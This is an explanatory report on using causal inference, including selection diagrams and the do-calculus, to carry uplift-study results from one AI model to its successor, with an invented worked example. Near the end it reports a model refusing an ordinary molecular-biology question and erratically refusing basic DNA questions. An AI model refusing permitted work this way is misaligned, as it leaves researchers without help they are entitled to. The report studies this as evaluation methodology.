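# Carrying uplift study results from one AI model to its successor with causal inference

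## What an uplift study measures and what changes when the model is replaced

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give some participants the model and the rest a stated alternative, usually the ordinary internet, and compare the two groups' results. The tasks range from fixing software to doing laboratory exercises that stand in for work on a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies increasingly consult the results when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs.

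Each result is about the models that the participants used. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with the internet alone. Someone deciding about a newer model wants the same number for that model, but usually no one has measured it. Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, has rules for when an experiment in one setting supports a conclusion about another. Using these rules to apply a measured effect to a new setting is called transport. In this report, the effect is transported from a source model, which the study tested, to a successor model, a later one that the study did not include.

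### Random assignment and potential outcomes

Write $Y_i(1)$ for what participant $i$ would achieve with access to the model, and $Y_i(0)$ for what the same person would achieve without it. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. The effect of access on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and nobody can observe it, because each participant does the task under one condition and the other outcome never happens. A study can still estimate the average over a population, written with an $E$:

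$$\text{uplift} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

When access to the model is assigned at random, the people with access (the treatment arm) and the people without it (the control arm) differ at the outset only by chance. The control arm's average therefore estimates what the treatment arm would have achieved without the model. If 24 of 60 people with access finish a task and 12 of 60 without access do, the estimated uplift is 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest or most skilled might choose the model, and the results would mix its effect with the effects of keenness and skill.

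Anyone who reuses a ratio such as 4.16 also needs to know the control group's score, because the same ratio can mean different gains. If the control group gets 5% of questions right, the gain is about 16 percentage points; if it gets 20% right, the gain is about 63.

Uplift can also be negative. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI tools, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions of "uplift", including one from OpenAI that means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants. A successor can improve greatly in that sense while its effect on users remains unknown.

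$Y_i(1)$ is a single number only if "access" means the same thing for everyone who gets it, and only if one participant's assignment does not affect another's result. Both conditions can be hard to meet in AI trials. A company can update a model halfway through, participants can pass on tips, and a control participant can open a chatbot at home. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, quote a researcher who contrasts this last problem with a drug trial, where people in the control group probably have no way of getting the drug.

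### The effect that a decision needs

With more than one model in play, "with access" is too vague. Let $Y(\text{old})$ be the outcome with the source model, $Y(\text{new})$ the outcome with the successor, and $Y(c)$ the outcome under control condition $c$. The study estimated

$$U_{\text{old}} = E_{P,t}[Y(\text{old}) - Y(c)]$$

for its population $P$ at its date $t$. The decision calls for

$$U_{\text{new}} = E_{P^*,t^*}[Y(\text{new}) - Y(c^*)]$$

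where the stars mark the population, date and control condition that matter to whoever is deciding. Any of them may differ from the study's, along with the model itself.

The control condition needs to be specified as carefully as the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a 2025 wet-lab trial (one with hands-on laboratory work) in which the control group had the internet, but firewalls blocked every known LLM tool, including the AI summaries on search engines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its threshold for biological risk relative to the tools available in 2021. A company that already pays for last year's model may care only about the successor's gain over that model. These baselines define three different effects of the same successor, which could easily differ a lot in size.

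The last of them can sometimes be measured directly. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and chance decided whether they worked with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A comparison of this kind can supply one part of a sum:

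$$E[Y(\text{new}) - Y(c)] = E[Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old})] + E[Y(\text{old}) - Y(c)]$$

The sum is valid only if both parts concern the same population, task, date and scale of measurement. For example, a speed-up on a programming task cannot be added to a success rate in a biology laboratory.

### Five things that change between generations

The most obvious change is in the model's answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed transcripts from the wet-lab trial and found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also worse at handling badly written questions.

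Safeguards also change between models. A successor may know more but also refuse more requests, so stronger safeguards can offset gains in capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that some models in the wet-lab trial ran without their biosecurity safeguards, so those participants used a slightly different product from the one ordinary customers got. In an uplift study, the same model with its safeguards on is a different treatment.

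The tools and interface can also change, including web search, the ability to run code or read images, and agents that carry out many steps without waiting for the user. During 2025, the developers in METR's research started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Some developers began doing other work while the agent ran, which made it hard to record how long a task took.

Users' skill with AI changes even when the model stays the same. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had the models' help. The novices were therefore not using good answers the models could give, so they seem to have plenty of room to improve.

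Lastly, the control group's resources change. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, and programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants. A control group working "without AI" may therefore use a good deal of what would have counted as AI in an earlier year.

Only the answers, the safeguards and the tools belong to the treatment. Participants in the treatment arm receive all three together, and replacing the source model with its successor replaces all three at once. Skill belongs to the participants, and the control group's resources belong to the comparison. As a rough test, a factor is not part of the treatment if it would still change when the developer never released another model. People would go on learning to use the old model, and search engines would go on changing. This test doesn't separate skill from treatment completely, because the wet-lab trial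 trained its LLM arm to use LLMs, and the skill gained from that training is part of what the trial assigned.

Confusing the success rate with uplift can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 40% of people succeed with the source model and 20% succeed without it, an uplift of 20 points. Two years later, 50% succeed with the successor, but 35% of the control group now succeed because free tools have improved. Uplift has fallen to 15 points even though more people can do the task. If the task is a proxy for something dangerous, the 50% describes the danger and the 15 points describe the successor's contribution to it. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the risk of losing sight of the overall danger a "boiling frog" problem.

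### Why nobody can rerun a trial like a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for models. When a new model comes out, its developer runs the same questions and gets a comparable score, often within days. Repeating a trial requires new participants, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning a laboratory task cannot start it again as a novice.

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 practitioners they had approached. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, with a median of 110 participants. Six dealt mainly with biology. One interviewee said reviewers had asked for a test of another model, and answered, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." Testing a new model would have required a new group of participants.

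The interviewees also reported that the source model itself may change. One had planned an experiment around publicly available models that could run code, but then saw many more refusals from what was nominally the same model, and the earlier version was no longer available. If such an update reaches only some participants, it undermines the comparison between the arms. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison may still be valid, but the estimate then describes exposure to a system that changed over some weeks, and there is no single source model to transport the estimate from.

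A sample of sixteen people, mostly in the United States and only one at an AI company, is too small and narrow to establish how large these distortions are. The difficulty of finding a control group, however, has been measured. In August 2025 METR began a second developer experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, that randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason; one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour compared with $150 in the first study, probably made these problems worse.

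The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks with most to gain had dropped out, and calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase. The repeat trial therefore did not yield a clean estimate for the newer tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* argues that the original measurements are unlikely ever to be repeated. That may be too pessimistic, since METR lists shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay as possible remedies. Its later pilot avoided the dropout problem by giving everyone a model, but this meant it no longer measured uplift over working without AI.

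Time is the other obstacle. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models (the most capable of their time) launched while it was running, according to an essay by one of its organizers (METR, 2026). Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The Center for Global Development notes that a trial can take two years or longer from planning to final measurements, by which time the AI model may no longer be available. Smaller trials are easier to run but may be inconclusive. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, lacked the statistical power to produce significant results.

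Cost is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The essay from METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. But only models that already exist can be added. The essay proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks in between, and raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models appear. On a twice-yearly schedule, a model released just after a trial would have benchmark scores but no measured uplift for months.

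### Reading a causal diagram

Filling that gap from an older trial requires a view of how access produces its effect. A causal diagram writes such a view down, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The simplest useful one for an uplift study has three variables:

access → advice quality → outcome

Access records which arm the participant is in. Advice quality is whether the help the participant gets on a step is correct and usable. Control participants also get advice, from web pages and textbooks, so advice quality has a value in both arms. The outcome is whether the participant succeeds at the task.

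An arrow means that one variable may directly affect another, by any amount. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct effect. No arrow points into access because access was assigned at random. The diagram also has no arrow from access straight to outcome, which assumes that the model matters only through the advice people get. That assumption could be false, because participants know whether they have the AI, and people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried that expectations alone might change how people perform. Anyone who takes this concern seriously should add an arrow from access to outcome.

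Suppose for now that the simple diagram is right, that good advice leads to success half the time and bad advice a tenth of the time, and that people get good advice 60% of the time with the model and 30% without it. The success rates are then

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.22$$

and the uplift is 12 points. The calculation splits the effect into how often people get good advice and what they manage to do with it.

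Estimating what people do with good advice is difficult because the trial randomized access but not advice quality. A careful participant may ask better questions and also have steadier hands. Carefulness then has arrows into both advice quality and outcome, so a simple comparison of well-advised and badly advised participants attributes some of the effect of carefulness to the advice. The transcript analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues has this limitation. It still gives some reason to place advice quality between access and outcome in the diagram, because it attributes part of the trial's low uplift to wrong advice from the models, where others had blamed the novices' lack of hands-on experience.

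A successor model changes how often access leads to good advice. Whether it also changes what people can do with good advice is a separate assumption. The diagram can show this assumption with selection nodes, which mark the mechanisms that may differ between two settings.

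## Drawing the model change as a selection diagram

Selection diagrams come from work on applying a study's results to a different population. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the example of a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities, the New York effect can be calculated by averaging the Los Angeles results for each age group over New York's ages. If they respond differently, that average is wrong, and more data from Los Angeles will not fix it. In the uplift problem, the study of the source model corresponds to the Los Angeles trial, and the same study, had it been run with the successor, corresponds to the trial in New York.

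Nobody appears to have published a selection diagram for uplift across model generations. The definitions, rules and proofs below are established theory, but the uplift diagram only illustrates how they would apply, and its numbers are invented. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that interpretability research has mostly not adopted these tools either. It discusses whether a steering vector (an adjustment to a model's internal activity) that makes GPT-4 more honest would work on other models.

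### What a selection node asserts

A causal diagram represents a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives its variable's value as a function of the variables with arrows into it and of unmeasured background factors. This function is the variable's mechanism. The mechanism for advice quality covers everything between a participant's question and the help they receive, including the AI model.

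A selection diagram for two settings contains every arrow of the causal diagram they share. It also has a selection node, written $S$, with an arrow into each variable whose function or distribution of background factors might differ between the settings.

An extra node cannot make the diagram false, because a node means only that the mechanism might have changed. Leaving a node out amounts to claiming that the mechanism has not changed. For example, a diagram with a node on advice quality but none on the outcome implies that people with the same advice succeed as often with the successor as they did with the source model. Someone with no idea what had changed would have to draw a node on every variable, and then the old study would contribute nothing.

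The formulas need a little notation. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of outcome $y$ when researchers set access to $x$ for everybody, while $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability among people who happen to have $x$. Random assignment makes a trial arm an estimate of $P(y \mid do(x))$. Records of people who chose a product for themselves give only $P(y \mid x)$. A star marks the successor's setting, and the selection node works as a switch between the settings:

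$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$$

Here $s^*$ is the switch's value for the successor. If $y$ is success, the successor's uplift is $P^*(y \mid do(1)) - P^*(y \mid do(0))$, where 1 means access and 0 means the control condition.

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if every causal model that fits both the diagram and the available data implies the same value for it in the new setting. The available data are experimental and observational data from the source, and observational data from the new setting. For AI, the observational data from the new setting might be records of how well people who chose to use the successor did with it.

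### Three rules for rewriting an effect

Finding out whether an effect is transportable means trying to rewrite $P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$ in terms of measured quantities. Pearl's do-calculus, introduced in 1995, has three rules for doing this. Each rule allows one kind of change to the expression if the diagram has no open path between certain variables.

A path is any sequence of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path (comparing only cases that share its value) usually blocks the path. For example, in the chain from access to advice to outcome, once the quality of the advice is known, access gives no further information about success. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. A collider blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it, or on something it affects, opens the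 path.

In words, the rules are:

1. **Adding or dropping an observation.** An observed variable can go if it gives no further information about the outcome, given the interventions and everything else in the expression. To check, erase all arrows into the variables set by intervention and look for an open path from the observed variable to the outcome.
2. **Swapping an action for an observation.** Setting a variable can become merely seeing it if the variable's own effects are its only link to the outcome. To check, also erase the arrows leaving that variable. Any path still open is a link of some other kind, such as a common cause.
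3. **Adding or dropping an action.** An intervention can go if it has no way of affecting the outcome, given the rest of the expression. The check is to erase the arrows into that variable too, unless it affects one of the observed variables in the expression, and look for an open path.

Under Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion, an effect transports if these rules, together with ordinary probability, can reduce $P(y \mid do(x), s)$ to an expression in which $S$ appears only in terms without a $do$. A term with $do$ but no $S$ is a result from the old experiment, and researchers can observe a term with $S$ but no $do$ in the new setting. A term with both describes an experiment on the successor, which nobody has run. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, describes the aim as separating the $do$ from $S$, whereas the rules are usually used to eliminate the $do$ altogether.

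### Placing the node on users, advice and outcome

The uplift diagram keeps the earlier chain from access through advice quality to outcome, and adds prior skill and control resources:

prior skill → advice quality, and prior skill → outcome

control resources → advice quality

Skilled people ask better questions, and they also do more with the same answer, so prior skill has two arrows. Control resources, such as search engines and free tools, help in this diagram only by improving the advice people find. The model itself is not a variable here, because it belongs to the mechanism that turns access into advice. (Treating each model as a separate version of the treatment is another way to set up the problem.)

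Suppose first that only the users differ, so that $S$ points to prior skill, $W$. Then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(y \mid do(x), w, s^*)\,P(w \mid do(x), s^*) = \sum_w P(y \mid do(x), w)\,P^*(w)$$

Rule 1 removes $s^*$ from the success rate, because every path from $S$ to the outcome runs through skill and the expression already conditions on skill. Rule 3 removes $do(x)$ from the skill term, because access cannot change the skill people had beforehand. The result is the Los Angeles formula with skill in place of age, which reweights the old results by user type. It requires no measurement of the successor, because this diagram has no selection node pointing to anything the successor would change.

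A selection node on access would not affect whether the old result carries over. If a different sort of person now chooses to subscribe, that changes who uses AI outside the trial, but the old study assigned access at random, so choice did not influence the effect it measured.

For a new model the natural place for the node is advice quality, $Z$. To keep the derivation short, take a trial in which everyone has the same prior skill. Splitting the outcome by the advice people receive gives

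$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid do(x), s^*)\,P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)$$

which is true of any two settings, by ordinary probability. Rule 1 then removes $s^*$ from the success rate if the outcome is independent of $S$ given advice and access, in the diagram without arrows into access:

$$(Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid Z, X)_{D_{\overline{X}}}$$

The condition holds here, because the only route from the selection node to the outcome goes through advice quality. The result is the transport formula

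$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(z \mid do(x))\,P(y \mid do(x), z)$$

The success rate at each quality of advice comes from the old trial, and the frequency of each quality comes from the successor. The success rate still depends on $x$, so the formula allows a direct arrow from access to outcome, as long as that direct effect is the same as before. For example, people could try harder when they know they have the AI.

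The term $P^*(z \mid do(x))$ still describes the effect of an intervention with the successor. If nothing affects both who uses the successor and how good their advice is, rule 2 turns the term into $P^*(z \mid x)$, which we can estimate from usage records. Pearl and Bareinboim derive this version for a quite similar case, in which two studies are run in the same place at different times and a drug's effect on a biological marker changes between them. They add that investigators can often run a second experiment to measure $P^*(z \mid do(x))$ directly, which costs more but requires weaker assumptions. For AI, that experiment is a bridging study, which randomizes access to the successor and scores the advice without following participants to the final outcome.

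The original definition of transportability allowed only observational data from the new setting, so it does not cover the second experiment, but later work does. In *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, Bareinboim, Lee and colleagues (2013) extended the theory to targets where researchers can run a few experiments. In *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, Tikka and Karvanen (2018) derived a formula of the same form for a single population in which an earlier experiment had measured only the intermediate variable.

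When prior skill varies, advice quality alone is no longer enough to condition on. Advice quality is a collider between the selection node and prior skill. With a weak model, the people who got correct advice are disproportionately those who ask good questions. With a strong model nearly everyone gets it. Success after correct advice would then differ between the models even if no individual had become better at using advice. Conditioning on skill as well solves the problem:

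$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P^*(w) \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, w)\,P^*(z \mid do(x), w)$$

This needs a measurement of skill, and a trait that improves both advice and outcome but that nobody measured would leave the path open.

If free search tools have improved since the old trial, a control group would now get better advice, so the formula's $P^*(z \mid do(0))$ term differs from its old value. A bridging study therefore needs its own control arm. Otherwise, it will measure the successor's advantage over the old search tools rather than the current ones.

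A node on the outcome is a much bigger problem. It means that people might now do better or worse with the same advice. Rule 1 can no longer remove $s^*$ from the success rate, because $S$ points directly at the outcome, with no variable in between. We can still find the success rate, but only if nothing affects both who uses the successor and who succeeds. Rule 2 then gives $P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P^*(y \mid x)$, so success rates can come straight from usage records. Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transport, because it uses nothing from the old experiment. The assumption is hard to believe for AI, because keen people probably pick up new models early and also work harder.

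If a hidden factor affects both whether people use the successor and whether they succeed, no formula can recover the successor's uplift from the available data. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves this by constructing two imaginary worlds that agree on all the available data but disagree on the effect. The paper builds its worlds from coin flips and logical functions, but the argument is easy to adapt to uplift. Suppose half of all people are keen, only keen people use the successor, every user succeeds and nobody else does. In world A, the model causes the success, so anyone given access would succeed and uplift is 100 points. In world B, keenness causes the success, so the model makes no difference and uplift is zero. The old trial could have had the same results in both worlds, because a selection node on the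 outcome allows its mechanism to have changed in any way, so even complete data from both settings could not show which world is the real one.

Using a diagram with no node on the outcome means assuming that people use correct advice as well as they did before. The transcript review described earlier did not test this assumption. It found that 2026 models no longer make certain mistakes of the mid-2025 ones, which is a good reason to put a node on advice quality. The assumption may fail for at least two reasons. First, an agent that carries out steps itself creates a route from access to outcome that does not depend on the user following advice. The theory assumes that both settings share one diagram. When they do not, Pearl and Bareinboim suggest starting from the new setting's diagram, and the agent's new route would then put a node on the outcome. Second, "correct" may be too crude a description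 of the advice.

### A worked example

In this invented case everyone has the same prior skill and advice on the task is either correct or not. Correct advice reaches 30% of the control group and 50% of people with the source model. People succeed 40% of the time with correct advice and 5% of the time without it, in both arms. The old trial's success rates are then

$$0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.155 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.225$$

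and the uplift is 7 points. Now a bridging study finds that 80% of people with the successor get correct advice, while the control group is still at 30%. The transport formula gives

$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.33$$

so predicted success is 33% and predicted uplift is 17.5 points. In this simple case, uplift is just the difference in how often people get correct advice multiplied by the difference that correct advice makes: $(0.8 - 0.3) \times (0.40 - 0.05)$. Every extra 10 points of correct advice are worth 3.5 points of success.

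If the successor also gives better explanations, and people who get correct advice succeed 60% of the time, the true success rate is $0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.49$.

| | Correct advice | Success with correct advice | Success without it | Overall success | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 30% | 40% | 5% | 15.5% | |
| Source model | 50% | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 7 points |
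| Successor, as predicted | 80% | 40% | 5% | 33% | 17.5 points |
| Successor, if its advice is also easier to use | 80% | 60% | 5% | 49% | 33.5 points |

The prediction is about half the true uplift. The bridging study would not reveal the error, because it measures advice and the change is in what happens after the advice is given. Even if the successor gave correct advice to everybody, the formula would return 40%, so no result of the bridging study could lead to 49%.

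A finer measure of advice can sometimes rescue the calculation. Suppose that correct advice comes in a clear form, with which people succeed 70% of the time, and an unclear form, with which they succeed 30% of the time. In the old trial a quarter of the correct advice was clear in both arms, which is where the average of 40% came from. With the successor, three quarters of it is clear. Using three levels of advice, the formula gives

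$$0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.49$$

which is right. Nothing about the people or the models is different from the last row of the table. With two levels, the diagram needed a node on the outcome. With three, the whole change passes through advice quality, and the node on the outcome can go.

A level can be added only if some participants in the old trial received advice of that kind. If the source model never gave a clear and correct answer, the old trial has no success rate for such answers to carry over. This requirement is called positivity, and it means that every combination of values must have some chance of occurring. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that the do-calculus rules depend on positivity and that earlier researchers had ignored this. Positivity may well be the harder condition to meet when the successor is much better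 than its source, because its best answers could be of a kind that no participant in the old trial saw.

### What completeness means

With a completeness proof, we can tell whether a transport formula doesn't exist or just hasn't been found. Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion is sufficient because a derivation proves that the effect transports. For effects of the form $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, it is also necessary. If no derivation exists, two worlds like A and B both fit the diagram and the data, and no statistical method can choose between them.

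On its own, the criterion is mostly useful for checking an existing derivation, because it does not specify which rule to apply when. Bareinboim and Pearl turned it into an algorithm that splits the effect into pieces and takes each piece directly from the source experiment if possible. Otherwise, it computes the piece from observations in the new setting. If neither is possible, it stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible, a particular arrangement of hidden common causes and selection nodes. They proved that every formula the algorithm returns is correct, and that it fails only when no formula exists.

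If a complete algorithm returns "no", the analyst therefore needs new data or a stronger assumption, and can stop looking for a better analysis of the old data. A "yes" still depends on the diagram being correct, and completeness does not ensure that the diagram includes every node it should.

The result also assumes nothing about the shape of the relationships, so any variable may alter the effect of any other. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this as a worst-case analysis and note that further assumptions, such as additive effects, can permit transport where the diagram alone does not. Weaker assumptions can help too. In the worked example, the 33% would be a minimum if we assumed only that people use the successor's advice at least as well as they used the old model's.

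Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Transportability*, extended completeness to any mixture of experiments and observational studies from any number of settings, including experiments in the target. Tabell, Tikka and Karvanen (2025), in *Clustering and Pruning in Causal Data Fusion*, point out that this result requires every dataset to include all the variables in the diagram, either measured or set by the researchers. It therefore doesn't cover a bridging study, which leaves out the outcome on purpose. Their example has the same form as the simplest uplift diagram, $X \to Z \to Y$, with one dataset on $X$ and $Z$ and another on $Z$ and $Y$. They report that no existing identification algorithm can decide whether this combination gives the effect of $X$ on $Y$, and that researchers must apply the do-calculus directly.

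Several methods cover part of the gap. Tikka and Karvanen treat each experiment as a separate setting and put a selection node on every variable that the experiment neither measured nor randomized, so an unmeasured outcome counts as one that might have changed. This turns the problem into an ordinary transport problem, but failing to solve it does not prove that the original problem has no solution. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Effect Identifiability under Partial-Observability*, give an algorithm for combining studies that measure different things. In their example, an exercise trial recorded age and blood pressure, and an observational study recorded body mass index, blood pressure and stroke. The effect of exercise on stroke can be identified from the two studies together, but not from either alone. Their condition is also sufficient but not necessary. *Do-search* (2020) describes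 open-source software that looks for a derivation by trying the rules systematically, though it slows down rapidly as the number of variables grows.

Even an exhaustive search through the do-calculus rules can miss a quantity that the data determine. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, gave the first general definition of completeness for the do-calculus. They confirmed that it is complete for several classic problems, but proved that it is incomplete for arbitrary collections of datasets that may each measure only some of the variables. Their counterexample has four measured variables and three datasets, each covering two of them. The datasets determine the joint distribution of another pair, but no sequence of the rules derives it.

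None of this affects the advice formula, because its derivation is valid and only a few lines long. It matters for someone who draws a larger diagram, plans a bridging study and finds no formula. Finding none would prove that the plan cannot work if every study supplied complete data, but it does not prove this when the plan relies on a bridging study.

Even where the theory is complete, it gives only a formula or a finding that the effect does not transport. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, object that this leaves practitioners with little to act on when the effect does not transport or when there are no data from the new setting, both of which are common. Anyone assessing a successor before a bridging study is in the second situation, with a valid formula but no data to put into it. Felekis and colleagues compute intervals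 for such cases, assuming that the changed mechanisms differ from the originals by no more than a stated amount.

### Whether the diagram only restates what is unknown

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that the method assumes what it needs to show. The hard part of judging a successor is knowing whether people use its advice as well as they used the old model's. The analyst guesses the answer when deciding whether to draw a node in the diagram, then uses mathematics to work out what follows from that guess.

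Much of this is right, and the theory's own examples support it. In a variant of the Los Angeles case, nobody has recorded age, and researchers have only a test of language skill that goes with age. If New Yorkers score differently because they are older, the effect may need adjusting. If they score differently because they learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies as it stands. The same data fit both explanations, so researchers need to know how the difference arose to decide where the node goes. An uplift study could easily face the same problem. If participants do better on a quiz about AI than those tested two years earlier, they may be more skilled, or the answers may have become common knowledge.

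Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires this kind of knowledge, and that it is more demanding than what an ordinary causal diagram requires. They defend it by comparing it with what researchers do otherwise. The traditional literature on generalizing from experiments lists "threats", or reasons why a result might not hold elsewhere. Citing a threat makes an author look prudent, while stating an assumption invites people to look for ways it could be false. As they write, "Researchers prefer therefore to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Unlike a stated assumption, a warning that results may not generalize gives readers nothing to dispute.

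The reply seems strong for uplift studies because decisions about new models go ahead regardless. A company that releases a successor after reading an old trial has assumed something about how the two models compare, even if nobody wrote it down. A paragraph saying that models, users and safeguards may all have changed is accurate but doesn't rule out any estimate. A laboratory instructor could reject a specific claim such as "People who get correct advice succeed 40% of the time, whichever model it came from", and the worked example shows how much it would matter if the instructor were right.

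The claim made by a missing node can also be tested, and the test can show that it is false. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a test of this kind on language models, using 4,961 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. The method uses one system's answers to learn how a cheap score predicts an expensive rating, then checks whether the predictions are right on average for other systems. They were right for a copy of the original system, a premium model and a version with different instructions, but for a system designed to be unhelpful, the true ratings averaged 0.31 below the predictions. The expensive rating came from GPT-5, so the result does not show that the relationship between a system's advice and people's success is equally stable.

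The equivalent check for uplift is to follow some users of the successor through to the final outcome. If the old trial had established the 40% precisely, following about 50 people with correct advice would be enough to distinguish 60% from 40% about four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level. That is most of a new treatment arm, so the check makes more sense for a single step of the task, where outcomes arrive quickly, than for a whole laboratory project.

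Some statisticians would rather not choose between "changed" and "unchanged." In a 2012 blog post, *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, Andrew Gelman did not object to Bareinboim's treatment of the related problem of selection bias, but found such problems easier to think about with multilevel models. For uplift, a multilevel model would let the success rate after correct advice vary from one AI model to the next and estimate from past trials how much it usually varies. This describes gradual change more naturally than a node that is either present or absent. But estimating the variation requires trials of several model generations on the same task. With only one trial, the analyst has to assume how large the variation is.

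## Measuring advice quality on the new model

The other quantity in the transport formula, how often people get correct advice, is easier to establish because researchers can measure it on the successor itself with a bridging study. In the cheapest version, researchers recruit nobody and ask the successor the questions that participants once asked the source model.

### Replaying the old questions

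A replay has five steps:

1. The trial's organizers keep every conversation and link it to the part of the task that the participant was working on.
2. Specialists choose decisions on which advice can be clearly right or wrong, and write down what counts as correct before they see any new answers.
3. Researchers send the successor each question, along with the conversation that led up to it. They do this several times, because a model may answer the same question differently on each occasion.
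4. Graders score the source model's answers and the successor's by the same rules, without knowing which model wrote which.
5. The successor's share of correct answers goes into the transport formula as $P^*(z \mid do(1))$. The success rate at each quality of advice comes from the old trial.

When researchers repeat a question, they should record the share of answers that are correct, since a participant would see only one answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on every question, grading only its most common answer would make it look almost always right. A replay also leaves out the control group, so researchers still need to check what people can now find without the model to estimate $P^*(z \mid do(0))$.

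Follow-up questions are a harder problem because, unlike a conversation's opening question, they depend on the source model's earlier answers, which the successor might never have given. For example, someone who followed bad advice may ask how to repair damage that a better model would have prevented. Replaying the whole conversation tests whether the successor can recover from the source model's mistakes, which probably underrates a better model. Replaying only opening questions discards most of the data, since participants in the wet-lab trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day.

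Old transcripts also reflect what people thought a model could do. In that trial, 40% of participants in the LLM arm never uploaded an image. They might well do so with a model they knew was good at reading photographs, but the transcripts don't contain the questions they would ask. The transcripts are also missing some images that were uploaded, because the organizers could not export files from Claude. If those conversations were replayed, the successor would get questions about images it could not see. If the successor is an agent that does the work itself, there may be no advice to grade.

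The successor may also refuse to answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) put one ordinary research question to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 answered and an expert grader gave it 75%. Two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) got 85%. That was one question and one grader, but it shows how a replay could score a more capable model below its predecessor. The same source describes refusals as erratic within a single release. In the same week, Opus refused basic questions about DNA structure and freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. A replay's refusal rate may therefore depend heavily on which questions it includes.

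Graders should record refusals separately from wrong answers, because people may believe a wrong answer but can still look elsewhere after a refusal. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports on an experiment in which accuracy fell from 27% to 9% when people had AI advice, and the share who answered "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Presumably much of the advice was wrong and people believed it. Developers could also design safeguards to give wrong answers deliberately. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, suggests that plausible but incorrect replies to high-risk questions may deter misuse better than refusals, which people can easily spot and work around.

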